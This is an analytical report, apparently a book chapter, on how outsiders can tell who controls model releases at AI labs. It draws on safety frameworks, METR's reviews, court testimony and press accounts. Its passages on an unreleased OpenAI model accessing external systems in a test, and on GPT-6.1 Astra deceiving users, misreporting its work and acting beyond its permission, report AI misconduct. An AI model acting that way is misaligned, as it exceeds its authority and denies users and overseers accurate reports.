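If a lab writes that its safety committee reviews every model before release, it is describing a process that it could change without breaking its word. It would be making a promise if it wrote that it will not release a model the committee has rejected. Neither statement is evidence that the committee has ever met. For that, an outsider needs something like minutes, testimony from someone who attended, or a report by someone who has seen the records.

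Outsiders can check a few promises themselves. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The updated version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, more than three months late. But most promises in a framework concern events inside the company, and outsiders usually find out that a lab has broken one of those only if somebody tells them.

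Labs sometimes disclose when they have not followed their own frameworks. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of its first framework by October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in others it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

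A lab can't report a lapse it hasn't noticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, says the company had not spotted the gap earlier and changed its past rating of the risk once it did. Anthropic may have believed what it published about its filters while the gap went unnoticed.

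### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. It promises not to deploy a model with a High ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model has a Critical ability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

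If tests suggest that a new OpenAI model has reached the High level for biological weapons, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Management then makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. In practice, Sam Altman or his delegate decides, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can veto the decision. Proposed changes to the framework also go to the group first and then to management.

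A rule against releasing a model before its risks are "sufficiently" low doesn't constrain Altman much if he also decides how low is sufficient, though the advisory group can still cite the rule in an argument.

A framework also can't show whether the roles it relies on are filled. In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the execution of its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

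OpenAI has since given better evidence that it will hold back a model. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before continuing. Because a pause of that size is expensive, it is more convincing than a published intention. But the account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell from it who ordered the pause or whether the advisory group had asked for it.

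OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework that month, and may since have replaced version 2.

### Anthropic gives the decision to two people

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy centers on risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers.

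Anthropic's own experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any development or release plans that depend on it. They must share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only after approving it.

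Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions.

Stokel-Walker noted that Anthropic's prospectus left unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The policy partly clarifies this. Two people make the decision, and the directors normally hear about it afterward. The board could still overrule them, because it has general authority over the company, but the policy contains no procedure for doing so.

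Two people can approve an Anthropic risk report, with one exception. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves if a decision to go ahead relies in major part on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. They would have to agree, for example, if Anthropic rated the risk from its models as high but wanted to go ahead because competitors' models were just as dangerous.

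Deciding which of these cases applies takes judgment, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about its interpretation. One of the two people whose power the exception limits therefore has a large say in when it applies. The officer couldn't easily abuse this, since the directors would soon see the report and could object, but the model might already have been released by then.

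Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, as they can most employees, the officer's approval is a weaker check than it appears.

Anthropic's policy puts some people in a position to contradict the company later. At least 200 employees must receive the full risk report, whereas until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review would be evidence of compliance, but Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

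### xAI names nobody

In the framework it put into effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with a model only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The framework doesn't specify who determines this.

The governance section of xAI's safety framework is one short paragraph that mentions "internal governance structures" without naming any. Elsewhere, xAI says "risk owners" are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but it doesn't explain who they are or whether they can stop a release. If xAI released a model with unacceptable risks, an outsider couldn't tell from the framework who had decided to release it.

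| Step | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | OpenAI staff | Anthropic's subject experts | xAI, with no team named |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues, and usually some outside experts | Not stated |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated |
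| Can overrule | Safety and Security Committee | Board, under its general powers | Not stated |
| Changes the framework | Management, after the group's advice | Board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | xAI, with no person or body named |

Anthropic's directors must approve every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, including minor ones, but they don't have to approve the release of a model that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider safe.

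### Labs that have published no framework

METR's list of developers with frameworks does not include Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI or Mistral. The list still gives version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so it would not include a framework that any of the four has published since then.

Some privately held labs have made general statements about safety. When Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, its founders wrote that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. Thinking Machines promised at its launch to keep a high safety bar for the models it released. In these statements, both companies described their aims, but neither named a person or committee that could hold back a model.

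A lab without a published framework may still review its models for danger. In a company of a few dozen people, the founders may discuss every important model together and see no need to write the procedure down. The laws that require frameworks mostly apply to developers with large revenues, so a young lab may not have to publish one.

Still, small labs can publish frameworks. METR's list includes one from Magic, a coding start-up far smaller than OpenAI. A framework takes little effort to write and can help a lab attract cautious customers and recruits who care about safety. A lab with a strong review process therefore has some reason to publicize it, and a lab's failure to do so is weak evidence that it has no such process.

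If a lab hasn't said who decides, the best guess without other information is that its chief executive does, because that is how companies normally work. OpenAI's framework also gives the chief executive the final decision, but Altman has to hear from an advisory group first, and a former employee could one day testify that he hadn't. If the head of a lab that has never described its review process skips a review, outsiders have no stated procedure to compare the decision with.

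### How outside graders score governance

Several organizations use such documents to grade companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has expert reviewers grade companies in six areas, including governance. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and the top grade in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last.

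For its 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. The governance indicators included a company's legal structure and its protections for whistleblowers. If a company didn't answer, reviewers graded it on what it had made public. A poor grade could therefore mean that a company was badly governed or only that it was secretive.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is narrower and more detailed. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores measure what the frameworks commit companies to do, so a lab could score highly without following its own framework.

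The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers scored only developers that had agreed to submit a report in 2024, but in 2025 also gathered evidence on some that had not. The indicators mostly concern matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models, so even a perfect score would not show who can stop a release.

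Readers can use grades like these to see which labs have published enough to be held to their commitments. The grades are much less useful for comparing how two labs actually make decisions, because the graders mostly see only public documents.

### METR checks Anthropic's account

METR has seen more than the public has, because Anthropic gave it private versions of its risk reports that differed from the public ones.

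The disagreement began with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which dealt with the chance that AI would take over the company's own research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the important possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR also distrusted Anthropic's staff survey, because its own earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report to reflect points raised in the review.

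By the next report, in August, the speed-up had become the main issue. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at "double the rate of progress", provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

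In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

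In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's own later estimate was also about two, but its range of roughly 1.3 to 3 would mean a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its findings and Anthropic's policy, and it looked to her as if the company had crossed the threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

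The threshold affects who has to check the company's work. Once a risk report covers a model past it, Anthropic must get an outside review if it has redacted so much that public readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic reported that it was still below two, so by its own account this duty did not yet apply, but it let METR review its work anyway.

Anthropic's public statement was true, since its central estimate was below two. But outsiders could not have learned from the public report how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. A lab's published account can therefore be accurate sentence by sentence and still give readers the wrong impression, especially when an estimate is near a threshold that triggers new duties.

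One case can't show how often this happens. It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic's documents are less reliable than other labs', because METR could compare them with private ones only with Anthropic's agreement. Labs that refuse such access may well have larger gaps between what they publish and what they believe. The review also supported Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was low, so readers have more reason to trust it now than in August.

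The public also did not see what convinced METR. Brinsa reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR received internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

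The terms of a review affect how much readers can trust it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication. The reviewers disclosed these terms and reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. Without such a statement, readers could not rule out that the company had allowed a review to appear because it was favorable.

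Most claims that a lab has kept to its framework have had no such check. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met, almost three months early, a goal of matching hundreds of outside bug hunters at finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic set the goal and ran the comparison itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original goal, the target date and the dates of the contests used for comparison, which is more detail than most companies offer and would help an auditor.

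### Can a lab just rewrite the rules?

A lab may later abandon a promise it has kept so far. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

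The reasoning may be sound, because if one careful lab stops and the others carry on, less careful labs could end up in the lead. But a pledge to pause would matter most when labs are competing. The pledge does little to hold back a dangerous model if the company withdraws it as soon as pausing looks likely to hurt the business.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have revised their safety frameworks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In August 2025 xAI said its framework set out quantitative thresholds, but the June 2026 version refers to thresholds without giving numbers.

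Smaller changes can be just as important and harder to interpret. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. After it missed its three-month testing deadline by three days in 2024, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. On July 8, 2026, a week before the date METR used for the models in its August review, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research. Under the new wording, a company whose overall progress was steady or slowing would not cross the threshold, even if AI made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

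Anthropic explained the change by saying that the threshold was meant to capture runaway self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, and METR's reviewers still thought the revised threshold might have been crossed. But the case shows why a company is badly placed to adjust a threshold that applies to itself, since outsiders can't easily tell whether it is clarifying the threshold or changing it to suit itself.

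Defenders of frameworks reply that a lab faces scrutiny when it changes a published text. Anthropic's board has to approve each new version, and the company records every change and, for most versions, posts a marked-up comparison with the previous one. When Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, journalists noticed and executives had to defend the decision, which they would not have had to do for a change to an internal memo. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the risk reports that replaced the pledge, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

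This reply works better for simple commitments than for complicated ones. Publicity makes it embarrassing to abandon a pledge that journalists can understand in a sentence, but it offers less protection for a threshold that takes a page to define.

A lab that misdescribes its safeguards in a published framework may also face legal claims from regulators, customers or, once it is listed, shareholders. Some laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, but labs have begun to address legal requirements in documents separate from their general safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal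 duties that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary.

The document with the most detail about who decides may therefore be the hardest to enforce. Before accusing a lab of breaking a commitment, an outsider should check which document contains the commitment and whether any law requires the lab to keep it.

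## Court records, departing staff and press investigations

A safety framework names the person who is supposed to approve a model, but to learn who actually approved one, outsiders need an account from someone who was there or messages written inside the lab at the time. Lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence of both kinds, though usually years after the events.

### How a lawsuit opens a private company's files

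In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand emails, chat messages, board papers and other documents relevant to the dispute. A company that hides or destroys such documents risks fines, or even losing the case. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in sessions called depositions. Lying under oath is a crime, and the lawyer asking the questions has often read the witness's old messages. By contrast, a company writes its own Form D and safety framework without being cross-examined about them.

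Most of what the two sides in a lawsuit exchange stays private. Courts usually let companies mark papers as confidential, and the public sees them only if a lawyer attaches them to a court filing or shows them at trial. Most lawsuits settle before trial. Anyone can use PACER, the federal courts' online system, to read documents that reach a federal court's file. It charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents.

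Lawyers also ask only about matters that might help their case. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His lawyers had good reason to ask whether Altman was honest and who had wanted control of the company, but much less reason to ask who approves a new model today.

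The trial took three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The nine advisory jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge accepted their verdict and dismissed his claims. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the jury rejected the case on procedural grounds, not on its merits. As a result, no court has ruled on whether the witnesses described Altman accurately.

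### What witnesses revealed about power at OpenAI

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, testified by video that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. She said the pattern concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." According to Click2Houston (2026), she said one starting point was her fellow director Ilya Sutskever confiding his own concerns.

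Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board in 2023. In it he accused Altman of pitting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout that year. They used it only after Sutskever, an executive who worked with him, brought them evidence. If Sutskever had kept his doubts to himself, the independent directors might have seen no reason to act.

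Mira Murati similarly described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that he had misinformed her about a safety review.

Altman disputed this account. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

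The witnesses' interests differ, which helps in weighing what they said. Murati now runs a competitor, so damage to OpenAI could benefit her. Sutskever also runs a competitor, but he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reported from the courtroom. He had a lot to lose by criticizing OpenAI's chief executive, which makes his criticism more believable.

Sutskever also said he changed sides in 2023 and signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. His account is direct evidence that the threat of a mass exit swayed at least one director, which outsiders previously had to infer from the timing.

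Some testimony concerned a much older struggle over control of OpenAI. Altman told the court that Musk had insisted on majority control of any for-profit version of the company and had offered only a vague promise that his share would shrink. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control," Altman said, according to Quartz (2026). The jury also heard about text messages, emails and Brockman's private journal, which KTVU's *Live updates* lists among the trial's revelations. A private journal is unusually good evidence of what its writer thought at the time, because they didn't expect anyone else to read it.

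### How late the sworn evidence came

Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) observed that the criticisms were not new. Reporters or the company had already published accounts of several of the main points.

| Matter, as witnesses described it | When it happened | First public account | Sworn account became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk sought majority control of a for-profit OpenAI | 2017 | March 2024, from OpenAI | May 2026 |
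| Sutskever took concerns about Altman to the board | 2023 | March 2024, from unnamed sources | Late 2025 |
| Altman misinformed Murati about a safety review | 2023 | March 2025, from a book | May 2026 |
| The board discussed a merger with Anthropic | November 2023 | Within days, from unnamed sources | Late 2025 |

The late 2025 dates refer to Sutskever's deposition. Lawyers took it that October, and it became public within weeks. Sworn accounts of events in 2023 therefore appeared two to two and a half years later.

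The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Sutskever had raised concerns about Altman with OpenAI's directors. His lawyer said that claims he had approached the board were "categorically false". Sutskever had approached the board, but a reader could reasonably have trusted a named lawyer over unnamed sources.

The testimony is evidence against one early explanation of the dismissal, that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over how fast to commercialize dangerous technology. Toner's reasons were about honesty and oversight, which fits WilmerHale's finding of a loss of trust. But the two explanations overlap, because a director who learns that the chief executive misinformed a colleague about a safety review has a complaint about both honesty and safety.

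News reports can also misstate sworn testimony. Khaleej Times reported Murati's testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" among top executives. A few days later, Bloomberg attributed the chaos in the same testimony to Musk. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, because Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and Murati was describing her time as Altman's chief technology officer. The transcript is a safer source for anyone who needs to rely on a particular sentence.

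### Why former OpenAI staff kept quiet until 2024

Few people have the money or the legal grounds to sue an AI lab. Many more have worked at one and left, but until May 2024 most former OpenAI staff had strong reasons to stay silent.

That month, the news site Vox published the terms OpenAI had been setting for departing employees. They had to promise never to criticize the company and could not acknowledge that the promise existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose equity they had already earned.

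The ban on mentioning the agreement did particular harm to outsiders' understanding. Almost no former employee criticized OpenAI, but their silence meant very little because the company had made criticism so expensive. Nobody bound by the agreement could explain this, so outsiders might have taken the silence as a good sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such a provision. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Anthropic, which had put similar terms in some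 severance agreements, dropped them that July.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's researchers working on the safety of highly capable AI had left. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company.

Confidentiality agreements still cover technical and business secrets, and a lab can dismiss current staff who break them. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Former employees may therefore be free to state a harsh opinion but not to give the details readers would need to check it.

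### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

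Coxon could have seen how his colleagues talked about risk and how hurried their work was, and he could compare the two companies because he had worked at both. As a training researcher, he is much less likely to have seen board meetings or the discussions in which the chief executive approved a release. He concluded that neither company was acting responsibly, but somebody could accept every observation he made and still think that a careful lab should stay in the race, which is roughly Anthropic's own position.

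He doesn't seem to have spoken out for money, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. That makes his sincerity more credible, but he still has no firsthand knowledge of discussions he wasn't part of.

Nolan quotes no reply from Anthropic as a company, but two current employees responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Both men are well placed to know what their colleagues believe, and both had reasons to stay silent. They corroborated Coxon's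 account of those beliefs but did not say who at Anthropic can act on them.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks later, had been closer to its releases. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Someone in that job would probably have seen test results, deadlines and drafts, and would know what the published reports left out.

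In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" and wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He was well placed to judge the second point. He also argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Anyone can assess this argument without having worked there. Defenders of the practice would answer that some problems appear only in real use, so it is better to find them while models are still fairly weak.

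OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but it did not admit or dispute any particular failure. The reply therefore doesn't help readers decide whether Robinson's account is accurate.

Many outlets covered the essay, including Bloomberg and NPR, but they were all reporting one man's account.

### What reporters can check and readers can't

A reporter investigating a lab usually tries to find several people with direct knowledge of an event, asks them for documents, and puts the claims to the company before publishing. The reporter knows who the sources are, what jobs they held and whether they have a grudge. If the sources are anonymous, readers know almost none of this and can't tell whether two newspapers relied on the same person.

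In November 2023, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery shortly before the board dismissed Altman, and that the letter was one factor in the decision. Another unnamed person told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Because the sources were anonymous, readers had no way to judge which was better placed to know.

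Sources who seem independent may also be relying on the same person. Sutskever said in his deposition that many of the screenshots he gave the board had come from Murati. A reporter who heard the same story from both of them might have counted two witnesses to events that only Murati had seen.

Press investigations also depend on who agrees to talk, and people who lost an argument or a job have more reason to call a reporter than people who kept their jobs and their equity. Suppose 100 employees watched a disputed release decision and 80 thought it was fair. If one in 40 of those 80 speaks to the press, and half of the other 20 do, a reporter will hear from two defenders and ten critics. About 83% of the sources will think the decision was unfair, compared with 20% of the employees who watched it.

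Selection distorts opinions much more than it distorts documents. A memo's authenticity doesn't depend on whether a critic or a defender of the lab leaked it. But critics choose which memos to leak, so they can release an authentic document without the message that explained it.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received what the company had promised. In 2026, shortly before the trial, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

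That finding is evidence about effective authority. The team had been promised a fifth of the company's computers, and somebody with more power evidently preferred to use them for other work. An outsider who had relied on the company's pledge would have greatly overestimated what the team's leaders controlled. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) recounts that those leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024.

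The New Yorker also reported that WilmerHale's investigation never produced a written report. For two years, people had asked OpenAI to publish more than a summary, and they may have been requesting a document that did not exist.

Two advocacy groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files in June 2025. The website collects concerns about Altman's integrity, conflicts of interest, safety practices and the company's planned restructuring, drawn mostly from news articles, books, court filings and OpenAI's own documents. Its compilers said that none of OpenAI's competitors had funded it.

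The site is useful as an index because readers can trace a claim to the article it came from. Some of its material has held up well, including accounts of Sutskever's and Murati's distrust of Altman, which both later described under oath. But its purpose was to document concerns, so it probably leaves out occasions when a director asked a hard question and got a direct answer. A compilation can also make one anecdote look like several if multiple books and articles repeat it.

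### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) cites a statement by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked.

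凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布下一代新模型GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's story, gives more detail. The model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its authority and not making it so lazy that it gives up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on safety.

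OpenAI can therefore stop a release late. The model was days or weeks from launch, and the company's annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company is unlikely to invent a failure that drives customers away, so OpenAI's own confirmation of the failure is credible.

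It is harder to say who stopped it. The accounts attribute the decision to the company, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government required it. Several people or bodies could have been responsible:

- Altman, who has the final decision under OpenAI's framework, may have followed his advisers or overruled them.
- He may have delegated the decision to someone else.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, may have done so.
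- Researchers may have objected so strongly that management saw no point in going ahead.

Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. She may have just been the person best able to explain it. She took over in July as interim head, and the safety teams answered to a vice president, Mia Glaese, according to Gizmodo. Glaese reports to the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

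The committee is perhaps the least likely of the four. Its distinctive power is to halt a model that meets the company's thresholds, but OpenAI said this one did not meet them, so management could have stopped it under its ordinary rules. Still, the public announcement would have been the same if the committee had privately threatened a veto.

The case also doesn't show what would happen if safety and sales conflicted. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so a manager who cared only about revenue might have delayed this model too. OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same base model, so it gave up one version and some time. Shelving a reliable, popular model because it could help someone build a weapon would be a harder test of who has authority.

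The Journal's story was partly OpenAI's own account, since Jain gave the paper an interview. About seven weeks earlier, the company had gone to Axios first with its decision to slow the release of an earlier Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It is worth checking who supplied the explanation in stories about a lab's caution, because readers may assume that a newspaper's reporters uncovered the story against the company's wishes.

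### Which accounts to trust first

When accounts of the same event conflict, the following order is a reasonable starting point, with the most reliable at the top.

| Kind of testimony | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Messages and memos from the time, obtained by a court | The writer was misinformed; lawyers show only the passages that help them |
| Sworn testimony | Memories fade; witnesses protect themselves; nobody asks the right question |
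| Press investigation with documents or several direct witnesses | Readers can't identify the sources; critics are likelier to talk |
| Named former employee, not under oath | The person saw one part of the company and may be unable to give details |
| Statement by the company or its lawyers | It protects the company or client and rarely names who decided |
| A single unnamed source | Readers can't judge the source's access or motives, and the source risks little by being wrong |

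A claim taken from a compilation should rank where its original source ranks. A statement should rank higher if it hurts the person or company making it, as Sutskever's testimony and OpenAI's confirmation about GPT-6.1 Astra did.

These sources are ranked by reliability, but the less reliable accounts often come first. Within days of Altman's dismissal, The Information reported that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger, and Sutskever confirmed the talks under oath two years later. Unnamed sources also correctly said that Sutskever had approached the board, while his lawyer was denying it. An outsider who waited for sworn evidence would have known neither fact when OpenAI's new board was being formed.

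On the other hand, Reuters' report about the researchers' letter appeared just as quickly, and nothing Toner or Sutskever reportedly said at the trial supports it. At the time, the reports about the merger and the letter would have seemed about equally credible to an outsider. It is sensible to act on such reports only as far as the harm from being wrong would be tolerable, and to revise when better evidence arrives. If sworn testimony about GPT-6.1 Astra takes as long as it did for Altman's dismissal, the public will learn in about March 2029 who shelved the model, but only if somebody sues.

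## What regulators can require, and how much of it becomes public

Regulators can sometimes demand a lab's internal documents without a lawsuit. They keep much of what they learn confidential, so the public may not find out who can stop a release even when a state knows. The fullest official account of who can stop a release at OpenAI came from officials who supervise charities.

### Why charity officials could question OpenAI

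A charity has no shareholders to monitor it, and the people it exists to help may never have heard of it. American states therefore let their attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, act for those people. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

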